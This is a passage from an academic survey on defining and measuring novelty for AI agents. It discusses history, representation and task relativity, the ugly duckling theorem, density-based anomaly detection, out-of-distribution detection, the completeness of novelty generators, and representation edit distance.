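Defining novelty by the environment does not make a comparison fair either. If the broadly trained agent does better at a gravity of 15, it may be better at adapting, or it may have already encountered that gravity in training. The evaluator cannot tell which without looking at the agents' training. SAIL-ON dealt with this by keeping the novelties secret from the people who built the agents, which is a way of controlling the agents' training history.

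Defining novelty relative to an agent is also incomplete, because testing whether an agent is prepared for a change requires a description of the change that does not mention the agent. For example, an engineer who asks whether a vehicle is prepared has to specify conditions in the sea, such as kelp or a current of three knots.

### New to a mind and new in history

Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction in research on creativity. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she separated psychological creativity (P-creativity) from historical creativity (H-creativity). An idea is P-creative if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if nobody has had it before. If a child works out Pythagoras's theorem unaided, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because the theorem has been known for about two and a half thousand years.

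Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turns Boden's account into a formal one. He starts with a universe U of all possible concepts. A set of rules, R, picks out the part of U that counts as, say, a sonata, and he calls this part the conceptual space C. He then divides C into two sets:

- C! contains the concepts that have already been discovered.
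- C? contains the concepts that have not.

The division between C! and C? depends on whose discoveries are counted. If C! contains only what one composer has written, everything in C? is new to that composer. If it contains what every composer has written, everything in C? is new in history.

Wiggins adds that the same creative act might be only P-creative in one society but H-creative in another that had never come across the idea, so Boden's distinction is not a simple choice between two options. Even historical novelty is therefore relative to a particular society's history.

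Molineaux and colleagues cite Wiggins as a precedent for novelty that is independent of agents. In their summary, he defines novelty as the property of a creative output that did not exist before. His own wording is more guarded, requiring that no "like or identical artefacts" existed before in the context where the new one appears. Applying this definition requires a measure of similarity, to decide what counts as "like", and a choice of what to compare with. It therefore supports the idea that novelty need not depend on a single mind, but novelty still depends on that measure and that choice.

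In later work he is closer to the agent-based side. Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, write I for the set of things an agent has experienced, and define a thing a as novel if

a ∉ I

They conclude that novelty makes sense only within a particular situation and is not intrinsic to a thing. They then prove that novelty is, in general, neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to change its mind.

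Novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change of hypothesis. An agent may give the same hypothesis whatever it observes, so nothing new will ever change it. Repetition can also change a hypothesis. For example, if an agent records its confidence as part of its hypothesis and raises that confidence each time a prediction succeeds, a familiar event changes the hypothesis every time it recurs. For agents that ignore order and repetition, however, a change of hypothesis does require something new.

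These agents are very simple, but the proofs show that "relative to an agent" is ambiguous. Something can be outside an agent's history without affecting its beliefs, and something already in its history can still affect them.

### History, representation and task

A judgement of novelty can depend on history, representation and task, and separating these makes the dispute clearer. History is the record with which the new thing is compared, and representation is how somebody describes the things being compared. The task determines which differences matter. Each can vary while the others stay the same. For example, two robots with the same past can have different cameras, and two identical robots can have different jobs.

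| Theory | History | Representation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Training examples | The classifier's features | The classes it has to identify |
| World novelty | One agent's past world states | The examiner's variables and units | Built into the dissimilarity measure |
| Observation novelty | One agent's past world states | What the perceptual operator lets through | Built into the dissimilarity measure |
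| Agent novelty | Only what has shaped the agent | The agent's internal states | Only through the agent's design or training |
| Environment transformation | None, but a baseline environment | The language of the description | Only in tests of relevance |
| Failure of knowledge | Only what the agent remembers or has learned | The agent's facts, rules and networks | Only in deciding whether a novelty matters |
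| Falsified hypotheses | The record of observations | The hypothesis set | Only through the choice of hypotheses |

Liu and colleagues treat novelty as relative to an agent's history, representation and task. Their novelty score compares a new input with the agent's training data, using the agent's internal encoding of both. Whether a novel input needs a new class depends on the application. If a system has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens, a tiger is novel but can still go into that class. The task also determines what the agent should attend to. For example, a self-driving car should ignore unfamiliar objects in shop windows.

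"World novelty" is a misleading name, because this kind of novelty is still relative to an agent. Boult and colleagues define a state as a world novelty "for an agent" at a particular time by comparing it with the states that agent has been through. The ancient kelp is therefore a world novelty for a vehicle that has just arrived. The word "world" means only that the comparison uses the full state of the world instead of the agent's observations.

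Boult and colleagues' dissimilarity measure for CartPole involves another agent, because it follows the actions of one that is optimal in the old world. Where nobody can build an optimal agent, they allow an arbitrary reference agent but warn that the measure will then depend on which one the examiner picks.

World novelty uses the distance from a state to the nearest past state. As long as the dissimilarity measure stays fixed, new experience cannot increase that distance, so a familiar state stays familiar. Under a measure based on what is typical, however, new experience can make a familiar state less familiar.

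In *Situated Novelty in Computational Creativity Studies*, Perišić, Štorga and Gero simulated a team of designers 300 times. Each design was a network described by three numbers. They counted a design as novel if it was more than two standard deviations from the mean of all the workable designs the team could reach in one step. In an average run, as the range of reachable designs grew, 187 designs stopped being novel, but 653 that had not been novel became so. The later designs resembled one another, so the standard deviation shrank and older designs that had been close enough to the mean no longer were. Perišić and colleagues acknowledge that another measure might give different trends. A theory that defines novelty as distance from experience therefore has to specify whether it means distance from the nearest case or from the typical one.

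The environment-based definition doesn't depend on an agent's history, but it needs a baseline environment, and the formalism doesn't specify which one to use. Gravity of 15 is novel if the baseline is 9.8, but the reverse is true if the baseline is 15. In practice, evaluators choose an environment that the agents or their developers already know, as SAIL-ON's evaluators did when they began each tournament with ordinary games. They therefore choose the baseline because of the agents' history, even though the definition leaves that history out.

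It also needs a relevance test to exclude edits that make no difference. The test Molineaux and colleagues wrote for object novelties relies partly on the scoring formula, which is a statement of the task.

Representation also affects their scheme, because the same change can fall under a different SAIL-ON level if the environment is described differently. Molineaux and colleagues call this "wiggle room". An earlier formalism by Molineaux and Dannenhauer had less of it, because it compared only the original and final environments, not the steps between them. But it could not express categories that people find natural, such as the eight levels.

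### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem implying that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the ugly duckling. The theorem makes it harder for proponents of the environment-based view to rely on a good enough description to capture which things in the world are alike.

Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, can form eight groups, including the empty one. If each group is treated as a property that its members share, A and B share two properties, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. A and D also share two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}. In general, n objects form 2ⁿ groups, and any two objects are together in 2ⁿ⁻² of them. If similarity is the number of shared properties, and every property counts equally, then all pairs of different objects are equally similar.

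A theory that defines novelty as distance from experience cannot work if it includes every property and weights them all equally. A new bird would then be equally far from every bird the agent had met before, whether it was a duckling or another swan. The distances can differ only if someone gives some properties more weight than others or leaves some out.

Watanabe's theorem rules out similarity without weights, but it does not show that the weights must come from an agent, so similarity could still be objective. The two swans share an ancestry, which helps to predict their anatomy, calls and diet, while the property of being either A or D predicts nothing else. An environment-based theorist could use such regularities to set the weights. The CartPole measure does something similar when it treats two worlds as alike if the same pushes have the same results in both.

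The ugly duckling theorem also has no effect on definitions of novelty that do not use similarity. Under a definition based on strict identity, the duckling is novel because the agent has never met that particular bird, however its features are weighted. The next swan is novel for the same reason, so this definition makes nearly everything novel.

### Re-encoding and density

Many novelty detectors estimate how densely past data fill each region of the data space and flag anything in a sparse region, rather than measuring similarity directly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the results depend on how the data are represented, even if the estimated density is exactly right.

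Suppose, for example, that a stream contains insects 1 to 3 millimetres long. Those under 2 millimetres make up 40 per cent and those over 2 make up 60 per cent, with lengths spread evenly within each group. The density is then 0.4 per millimetre for the short insects and 0.6 for the long ones, so a detector would rate the short ones as more unusual.

Now suppose that the detector receives the cube of the length instead, as a rough measure of volume. No information is lost, since anybody can take the cube root. But cubing stretches the scale more for long insects than for short ones, and density falls where the scale stretches. The general rule for an encoding f is

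new density = old density / |f′(x)|

where f′(x), the slope of f, is 3x² in this case. At 1.5 millimetres, the new density is 0.4/6.75, or about 0.059. At 2.5 millimetres it is 0.6/18.75, or 0.032. The long insect is now the more unusual of the two, although it is the same insect in the same stream.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible encoding can give every point any chosen density by altering only one of its coordinates. The original density must be positive everywhere. An encoding can also make every density equal, so that a detector cannot use density to tell points apart. With two or more coordinates, an encoding can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the encoded data follow a standard normal distribution, for example, therefore does not determine which points are anomalous.

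They also give an example with an unaltered encoding, a generated image of 15,625 pixels in the usual red, green and blue values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and fewer still are one particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but the detector flags only the grey ones. The white pixels occupy a tiny region of colour space and the black ones a region a thousand times larger, so the two have the same density if about one pixel in a thousand is white.

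The proofs apply to continuous data. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar problem arises with text, where the probabilities depend on how the text is split into words or symbols. The proofs also assume that the data could in principle fall anywhere. If some region is impossible under the old distribution, a point there is an outlier in every reversible encoding.

Two kinds of measure are unaffected by re-encoding. One is the probability of a whole region, though someone has to choose the region. The chance of finding an insect over 2 millimetres long is 0.6, and so is the chance of finding one over 8 cubic millimetres. The other is the ratio of the data's density to a background density that describes where one expects anomalies to fall. Re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

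The background is still a choice. If anomalies are evenly spread over length, the ratio is 0.8 for the short insect and 1.2 for the long one, so the short one is more suspect. If they are evenly spread over volume, the ratios are about 1.5 and 0.8, so the long one is more suspect. Like Watanabe's theorem, this doesn't settle how to choose. Physics or knowledge of the streams might justify one background over the other, but the density of past data alone cannot.

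### The same dispute over image classifiers

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike a model's training data, have reached the same disagreement. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that nobody can say exactly what "unlike" means. They brightened pictures step by step and gave them to an image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. It is not obvious at which step the pictures leave the training distribution. They write that, strictly, only the training data are unambiguously inside it.

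They propose to look for a model's mistakes instead. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and let Ω(x) be the correct one. The model's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

and anything else is out of scope. Another model with different weights will have a different scope, even if it trained on the same pictures. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make a similar proposal, which is to detect the examples that a deployed model cannot predict correctly, whether the cause is a new category or an altered picture of an old one. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) remarks that their criterion exposes problems in existing methods without solving them.

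Guérin and colleagues used the true labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector for two kinds of neural network and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new categories, the detector still typically missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar kinds of picture. With brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

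Detectors can flag an input as novel even when the classifier handles it correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that seven detection methods could not reject most pictures of new categories without also rejecting many altered pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The argument is persuasive for a monitor meant to block wrong answers. As a definition of novelty, though, it awkwardly counts familiar inputs as novel when the network gets them wrong. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 pictures it was trained on, so those pictures are out of scope even though the network has already seen them. The definition takes account of the task but ignores the agent's history. It would also put the CartPole agent in scope at a gravity of 15, because the agent still chooses the right pushes even though all its predictions are wrong.

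Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the same detectors for the opposite reason. They want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but argue that the usual methods measure the model's response instead, by checking whether its features are far from those it had in training or whether it is unsure which label to give.

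Neither a model's features nor its uncertainty reliably indicates where an input came from. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard detector that used those features scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models are also often uncertain about ordinary pictures that contain several known objects. And when the researchers set detectors to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, those based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 models.

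They also confirm in practice what Le Lan and Dinh proved about density. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar data follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The value 2 is about seven times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar distribution. But a perfect model of the familiar data assigns 2 and −2 the same density, so a test that flags 2 as unfamiliar because of its low density also wrongly flags −2.

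Guérin and colleagues want detectors to depend more on the model, while Li and colleagues think they depend on it too much. Both can be right, because the two groups want different information. An operator deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know about errors, while one deciding whether a camera has failed or a new species has arrived needs to know about the source. A detector that is good at one task may be poor at the other, so evaluators should state which they are testing.

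### When nobody can list an agent's experience

The definitions based on history assume that someone has a record of that history. An examiner can easily keep one for a CartPole agent, but no examiner can list everything that a model trained on much of the web has seen, let alone compare a new state with every entry.

It is unclear what a language model's record of experience should include. If reading about something counts as experience, the record includes every description in the training data. Otherwise, the record starts when the model first acts, and an examiner could keep a complete log. But then the first read-only directory the model encounters would be a world novelty, even though the model could explain what one is. Muhammad and colleagues' definition handles this better, because anything an agent can recall or derive is not novel to it, wherever the knowledge came from.

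Detecting novelty remains a problem even when models are trained on more data. Li and colleagues examined DINOv2, a large image model trained on internet-scale data. They used its features to train a simple classifier to distinguish pictures in ImageNet's 1,000 categories from pictures in other categories. Even with examples of both kinds to learn from, the classifier scored more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but strictly the claim applies only to classifiers that draw a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might do better.

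The experiment also shows that at this scale "novel" comes to mean new to the task rather than new to the model. DINOv2 had presumably seen many of the out-of-distribution things during its training, but they counted as out-of-distribution because they were not among ImageNet's labels, which define the task.

Definitions based on changes to the environment remain usable for such agents. An evaluator who makes a directory read-only knows exactly what has changed, whatever the model has read. Definitions based on error or regret also remain usable, as long as somebody can check the answers. The knowledge-based definition is usable in a weaker form. Nobody can determine from a network's weights everything it could derive, but an evaluator can describe a situation to the model and ask what will happen. A correct prediction is good evidence that the situation is not novel to the model in this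 sense. A wrong prediction is weaker evidence that it is novel, because models sometimes fail to use what they know.

Evaluators can use distance from experience for only part of an agent's history. They can log what the agent does after release, or test it on things that did not exist when its training ended. They can also generate rules at random, so that the agent is unlikely to have met that exact combination. This makes strict novelty probable, but evaluators still don't know how close the new rules are to others the agent has seen.

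Controlled experiments could measure how much each kind of relativity matters. To test history, researchers could take two copies of a model, give one extra training that includes the altered environment, give the other the same amount of training without it, and compare their reactions to the change. Researchers would not need to know what else the model had seen, because both copies share that history. To test representation, they could rename every tool and file consistently without changing how the environment behaves. If a detector then raises an alarm, it is responding to the new names. To test the task, they could keep the environment and the model fixed and change only what counts as success.

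Repeated exposure is an easier way to test whether something is new to an agent. If the agent improves over several attempts at an altered environment, but not at an unaltered one of similar difficulty, it probably lacked some knowledge that it has now gained. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. An agent that succeeds from the start may already have known what to do, or its usual habits may happen to work. An agent that keeps failing may be facing something new that it cannot learn, or something familiar that it has never been able to do.

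## Can a list of possible novelties be complete?

To measure how well an agent copes with novelty in general, an evaluator would ideally test it on every kind of novelty. Boult and colleagues argue that no theory can generate every kind. Molineaux and colleagues claim that their framework completely describes how a general class of environments can change.

### Generating novelties and judging them

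A constructive theory starts from a description of a world and generates novelties by applying a set of edits to that description. One example is T-SAL, the language Molineaux and colleagues use to rewrite the rules of CartPole. An implicit theory instead provides a test for whether a given state is novel, such as whether the state's dissimilarity from everything in the agent's experience exceeds a threshold.

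To return to Boult and colleagues' comparison, an equation such as x² + y² − 1 = 0 defines a circle of radius 1. Anyone can check that the point (0.6, 0.8) lies on the circle without drawing it, since 0.36 + 0.64 − 1 = 0. A constructive definition would give a procedure for producing the points, such as taking (cos θ, sin θ) for every angle θ. Both definitions give exactly the same points, so a constructive definition is not always incomplete. The case against constructive theories of novelty must therefore depend on some feature of open worlds.

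### The incompleteness argument

The argument takes up a single sentence of the paper. Set out in steps, with the last premise supplied, it runs:

1. A constructive theory consists of defined worlds and states, with an enumerable set of transformations between them.
2. Any such collection is, by definition, a closed world.
3. An open world can contain novelties that lie outside any closed world.
4. Therefore every constructive theory leaves some novelties out.

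A set is enumerable if its members can be put in a sequence, possibly endless, in which each one eventually appears. The whole numbers are enumerable, but Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are not. T-SAL allows real values, so gravity in an altered CartPole could be any number between 9 and 10, and no sequence includes all of those. Read literally, the premise about enumerable sets is therefore false for T-SAL. This makes little difference, because people can only write edits of finite length, which are enumerable, and a theory that covered every strength of gravity but nothing else still couldn't add a second cart.

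Whether such a collection is a closed world depends on who must have provided for everything in it. Suppose a chess program's developers assumed the usual six kinds of piece, and an evaluator uses T-SAL to add a piece that jumps three squares. T-SAL could always express that piece, so the world was closed for the theorist. But neither the program nor its developers had provided for it, so the world was open for them. The premise therefore fails for the agent, which is what the evaluator wants to test.

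The premise that an open world always contains something more is a claim about the world, so no definition can establish it. If it is true, every list of novelties has a gap, but it doesn't follow that some particular novelty will be missing from every list. Anyone who notices a gap can add the missing case, though the longer list would still have a gap somewhere else.

### Generators that never run out

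Molineaux and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their framework is the first to provide infinitely many novelties without experts crafting them by hand. Its rules can create an unlimited number of new objects during a run. But an infinite set of novelties can still be incomplete. For example, a generator that only adds more carts can produce infinitely many novelties without ever producing a gust of wind.

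*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), a paper on knowledge in economic models, distinguishes innovations from emergences. An innovation adds or removes a type or relationship within the framework in which the model is written. An emergence changes the theory itself, because the existing theory cannot explain it, and no number of innovations adds up to one. Every T-SAL edit is an innovation, including those that add new types and rules.

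A more ambitious generator could list every computer program, shortest first. The list would include a program for every environment that a computer could simulate, including those nobody has imagined. A theory can therefore be enumerable and still be complete, unless the world does things that no program can simulate.

Most programs on that list would be useless, because they crash or run forever without producing a next state, and no general procedure can weed them all out. Suppose instead that a program generates only working environments, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. For simplicity, each gives an observation of 0 or 1 at every step. Now define another environment, D, by

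D(n) = 1 − Eₙ(n)

At step n, D gives the opposite of what the nth environment gives at that step. D always gives an output, because every environment on the list does. But it differs from E₁ at step 1, from E₂ at step 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. If D were added, the same method would produce another missing environment. This is Cantor's method again, and it proves a version of the conclusion that Boult and colleagues reach. But D is an artificial environment, and the proof gives no reason to think that a generator will miss anything an engineer would care about.

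### The limits of an implicit theory

An implicit theory has an advantage over a list because it can recognise a novelty that nobody foresaw. For example, an open-set classifier can reject a raccoon even if its developers never thought of raccoons.

But an implicit theory also starts from a fixed space. Boult and colleagues describe a world state as a list of numbers taken from a set of allowed states, and the dissimilarity function compares only members of that set. They add that the set can be just the region of the world that matters to the task, or even a finite collection of items, in which case the implicit theory covers far less than T-SAL does.

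Suppose there is a magnet hidden under the CartPole track and the cart is made of steel. The state has variables for gravity, masses, lengths and forces, but none for magnetism. The theorist could record the magnet's pull as a sideways force, which captures its effect on this cart but not its cause. The theorist could instead add a variable for magnetism, but under the framework's rules that produces a different theory. The comparison with an equation has the same limit, because an equation in x and y can classify only points on the page.

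The fixed space is less of a problem for observations. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different pictures, so an implicit theory can classify everything the agent will ever see through it as novel or not. The classification may still be wrong, as it was for the CartPole detector that missed nearly all the changes in how the flying balls affected one another. Boult and colleagues advise care in deciding beforehand what matters to a task, and they concede that the real world may change in ways that even an oracle's assumptions don't cover.

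So the objection also applies to any fully specified implicit theory. Defenders of the framework can answer that it lets each user choose a new set of states. In the preface to their book for SAIL-ON, Boult and colleagues recommend a theory matched to a specific domain, because an environment can configure itself in a "practically infinite number of ways". The answer is fair, but defenders of T-SAL can give it too, since they can extend their language.

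### Complete over a class or over the world

The claim by Molineaux and colleagues concerns the class of environments that T-SAL can describe. One precise version is that, for any two environments in the class, some sequence of edits turns one into the other. This is easy to show for the rules, because each description is finite and the edits can add or remove every element of it. An author can therefore delete all the old rules and then add the new ones.

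For starting states, the claim is not quite true. A scenario generator can include a list of fixed values, such as a gravity of 9.8, which override any random ones. The published edits can replace a fixed value with another fixed value, but none can delete it. So no sequence of edits can turn a CartPole with fixed gravity into an otherwise identical one with random gravity. An author could work around this by defining a second gravity property and rewriting the rules to use it, and adding one more type of edit would close the gap. Such gaps can be found and repaired because the class is defined exactly.

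Completeness over the world would require every change that could happen to an agent to match some sequence of edits. Changes in what an agent can observe show how much the two kinds of completeness differ. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that T-SAL cannot describe the failure of a robot's GPS receiver. Someone writing in T-SAL might add a property for the GPS reading and then blank it out. But the language cannot state that the robot sees the reading and not its true location, so blanking the reading need not deprive the robot of any information.

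T-SAL could be complete over its own class of environments and still omit the loss of GPS, because no environment in the class specifies what an agent observes. Any robotics engineer would list this failure among the things that can go wrong. The implicit framework handles it easily, because its perceptual operator can change over time.

Boult and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct for T-SAL, but the reason is that the language lacks a kind of statement, not that novelties can't be enumerated. Adding more edits would not supply that kind of statement. A new version could specify what each agent observes, but it still could not describe a rival whose program had changed. Whether such repairs would ever end is an open question that an argument about lists cannot settle.

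### Tests on undisclosed novelties

An evaluator with an incomplete list of novelties can at least keep it secret. In its call for proposals, DARPA told the generator teams that their most important challenge was to make novelties that neither the agents nor the agents' developers could easily predict. It preferred unpredictable generators to programs that select from a large set of predefined situations.

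The Monopoly evaluation was closer to selection. Kejriwal and Thomas used a library of about 45 to 50 novelties, some of which could vary at random, for example by using three, four or five dice. They kept the evaluation generator secret and published another one for practice. They consider a test on truly unanticipated novelty the closest proxy for how an agent would react in the open world. Musliner and colleagues, who built one of the agents, count evaluation on "unrevealed" novelties among the programme's innovations.

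The builders still knew a good deal, including which game their agent would play. DARPA also planned for agent teams and generator teams to update the novelty hierarchy together, so the builders would help write the categories that the hidden novelties came from. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically released small sets of test novelties to help the teams improve, and trusted that no agent would deliberately exploit accidental cues in the software.

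The builders could also expect most tests to contain a novelty. Musliner and colleagues found that false alarms improved their detection score for this reason. When they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent, it raised fewer false alarms but also made fewer correct detections.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a tournament has 9 normal games followed by 31 with a novelty, and a detection counts as correct if the agent raises an alarm after the change and none before it. An agent that raises an alarm at random in 5 per cent of games will be correct with probability

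0.95⁹ × (1 − 0.95³¹) ≈ 0.50

The agent would score 50 per cent without looking at the board. It would also raise at least one false alarm in 87 per cent of tournaments of 40 normal games. Evaluators therefore need both hidden novelties and tournaments in which nothing changes.

### What a hidden test can show

Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) report on the strictest version of the Monopoly test in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*. The evaluators hid the novelties from them, and they hid their agent's design from the evaluators. The agent faced more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It raised no false alarms and detected every novelty in every category except the hardest relation novelties, where it was correct in 80 per cent of tournaments. The agent could detect one of those only if it owned all the green properties,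 which are among the most difficult to collect.

All the novelties were actions, interactions or relations, and the agent's knowledge base had a separate part for each. To characterise a change, the agent searched through possibilities its builders had supplied. In one example, a player with $500 pays to leave jail and has $477 afterwards instead of the expected $450. The agent tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that $23 fits. If the new rule had set the fine at 4.6 per cent of the player's cash, the agent would still have inferred a $23 fine and been wrong the next time a richer player paid.

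The result is good evidence that the agent's methods extend to particular changes its builders had not seen. An agent that always assumed a fine of $50 would have failed. The result is not evidence about changes outside the three categories. Thai and colleagues say one weakness of their agent is that it has no explicit model of its opponents' strategies with which to detect changes in them.

An evaluator can use statistics to extend a result to other novelties from the same generator. If the evaluator draws 20 novelties at random and an agent detects them all, the agent's detection rate for that generator is probably above 86 per cent, because an agent with a rate of 86 per cent would detect all 20 only about one time in twenty. But this calculation doesn't cover novelties that the generator cannot produce, since they had no chance of being drawn.

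The choice of generator can also greatly change the score. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for a Monopoly agent that an independent evaluator tested in SAIL-ON. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, the agent detected 85 per cent of attribute novelties but only 45 per cent of class novelties. Its detection rate would therefore have been almost twice as high on a library of only attribute novelties as on one of only class novelties.

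Hiding the novelty from an agent's builders is enough to make a test fair, just as an exam is fair when only the examiners know the questions. Under DARPA's definition, a rule that the builders never considered can be novel even if the evaluator knows it well. This also answers the objection that a generated world is closed, since the world is open to the agent acting in it. But a fair test can still cover only a small part of the possible novelties. It can rank agents on one generator's novelties without providing any estimate of how often they would fail elsewhere.

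The same gap appears in proposals for testing generative AI. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls for tasks that a system has never met in training or development. It describes a small ring around each training example and excludes any test item that falls inside one. This keeps test items away from what the system has seen, but it doesn't make them cover everything outside the rings. An evaluator also has to decide how to measure similarity and how similar a test item can be to a training example before it is excluded.

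Evaluators could estimate how much their lists leave out with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately. One lists 40 kinds of novelty, the other lists 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team has found a fifth of the second team's kinds. If it has also found a fifth of all kinds, the total is 200, and 120 are on neither list. People tend to think of the same things, so the true total is probably higher. Bercasio and colleagues offer their random generator partly to reduce the bias of human imagination, so it could replace one team, though only for changes that T-SAL can express.

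## Do the theories predict which novelties are hard?

An evaluator who cannot list every novelty could still concentrate on the worst ones if there were a way to predict which those are. DARPA wanted SAIL-ON to produce measures that match how much difficulty a novelty causes AI systems. Distance from experience is not such a measure, because the CartPole agent balanced just as well when gravity was far from the value in its simulation. Regret tracks the harm, but evaluators usually have to watch the agent act before they can calculate it. Researchers have therefore tried to predict difficulty from how much the agent has to change, how complex its surroundings are, and the type of novelty.

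### How much an agent must edit

*Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) proposes measuring a novelty's difficulty by how much an agent must edit its skill programs to adapt. A skill program consists of a representation of the situation, such as a set of facts, a formula or the weights of a neural network, and a procedure that uses the representation to make predictions. The procedure stays roughly the same size whatever the agent learns, so adapting mostly means editing the representation.

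The proposal is based on Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information content. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input.

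Let Pre be the best program the agent could have built from its training, and Post the shortest program that performs acceptably once the novelty is present. The difficulty is then

K(Post | Pre) / K(Post)

where the agent's built-in abilities also count as part of the input. Alspector adapts this ratio from François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. A value near 0 means that the old program is almost enough, and a value near 1 means that it is no help.

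Because the CartPole agent only has to perform acceptably, it needs no edit when gravity rises, and the difficulty is correctly zero, but a sideways force does require an edit. In this case the ratio predicts difficulty better than distance from experience does.

No procedure can compute K for every string, so Alspector substitutes C, the length of a program after compression. The result is the representation edit distance, or RED. In one version,

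RED = (C(Post) − C(Pre)) / C(Post)

In one of his examples, an agent that predicts y from x has learned the formula y = 3x² + 7x + 2. If each coefficient takes 8 bits to store, the formula takes 24 bits. The data then start to follow a different curve. For each candidate formula, the agent adds the bits needed to store it to the bits needed to record how far the data deviate from it, and it chooses the formula with the smallest total. If the old formula leaves 600 bits of deviations and a formula with an extra x³ term leaves 400, the totals are 624 and 432. The agent adds the term, its formula grows to 32 bits, and RED is (32 − 24)/32, or 0.25.

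Now suppose that only the 3 changes, to a 5. The formula still takes 24 bits, so this version of RED gives zero, even though nearly every prediction was wrong until the agent made the change. Counting the bits that differ would fix this, since up to 8 of the 24 have changed. Alspector leaves open how to count edits, and the choice affects which novelties count as hard.

His longest example is the novel coronavirus. Knowing that it was an infectious disease was enough to recommend quarantine and hand washing. People added masks and distancing after discovering that it spread through the air. Developing a vaccine required knowing its genome and the shapes of its proteins. The virus was equally new in each case, but the amount of new knowledge needed depended on what people were trying to do and what they already knew. For example, a company with vaccine technology may need only the shape of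 a new variant.

Alspector therefore divides the edit distance by the sum of the agent's prior knowledge and relevant experience. The practical formula for prior knowledge, (C(Post) − C(Pre))/C(Post), mistakenly gives 0 to an agent that can already do the task, even though such an agent should score 1 by definition. Subtracting the result from 1 would correct this.

RED has a more serious limit as a predictor, because calculating it requires Post, and anyone who has Post has already solved the novelty. For simulations, Alspector suggests that a developer with access to the whole novelty generator write a near-optimal agent, so that evaluators can measure how far other agents are from it. This would give a forecast for each new agent, but only for novelties the developer had already worked through.

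RED also measures only the size of an edit, or how much an agent has to learn, and not the effort of finding it. A 20-bit code that unlocks a door is a tiny edit, but an agent with no hints might need a million attempts to find it. A new price list for a thousand products is a long edit, but an agent that receives the list can copy it at once.

### Three novelties in Monopoly

Alspector ran no experiments. Solaiman and Bhargava (2022), in *Measurement of Novelty Difficulty in Monopoly*, tried to calculate RED for a real game. They represented the state of the game as a graph. Some nodes are things such as players, dice, cards and squares, other nodes hold values, and the links are attributes such as "owned by". They used graph edit distance as their measure, which is the least adding, deleting and relabelling needed to turn one graph into another.

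They played ordinary and altered games with a rule-based agent and the same random seed, then compared the two graphs turn by turn. One novelty changed the number and state of the dice, another changed rents and property values, and a third changed the positions and lengths of squares. The scores appear as curves over about 170 turns, on a scale from 0 to 600. The changed rents and values gave the smallest distances and the changed squares the largest, so Solaiman and Bhargava rank the former as easiest to adapt to and the latter as hardest. (Their general formula has the inequality backwards, with the harder novelty producing the smaller distance.)

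The ranking may be right, but the experiment is not evidence for it. The agent used a fixed strategy, so it did not adapt, and the study does not compare the distances with how well any agent played. The distances also include ordinary variation between games. An extra die sends players to different squares from the first turn, so they buy different properties and hold different amounts of cash. Two unaltered games with different rolls would differ in the same ways, but the study did not measure that difference and so cannot subtract it.

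The graph can be misleading even without dice. Recolouring only Boardwalk changes one value in the graph, while recolouring both blue properties changes two but is harmless. The larger edit matters less because the graph describes the board, not what a player has to do differently. Alspector's definition avoids this problem by counting only the edits needed for acceptable performance.

Solaiman and Bhargava knew they needed a learned representation and tried to build one. They trained a reinforcement learner on the graph, for 3,000 games with one method of summarising it and 6,000 with another. The learner improved at first but got worse after a few thousand games, and training did not converge. They therefore never calculated the distance RED requires, between what an agent knew before a novelty and what it had learned afterwards.

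### Complex surroundings and hard tasks

Doctor and colleagues base their account on the agent's environment. They define complexity as a property of the whole space of possibilities, and difficulty as the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. Complexity is separate from difficulty, but it should affect how hard a novelty is to detect, characterise and adapt to.

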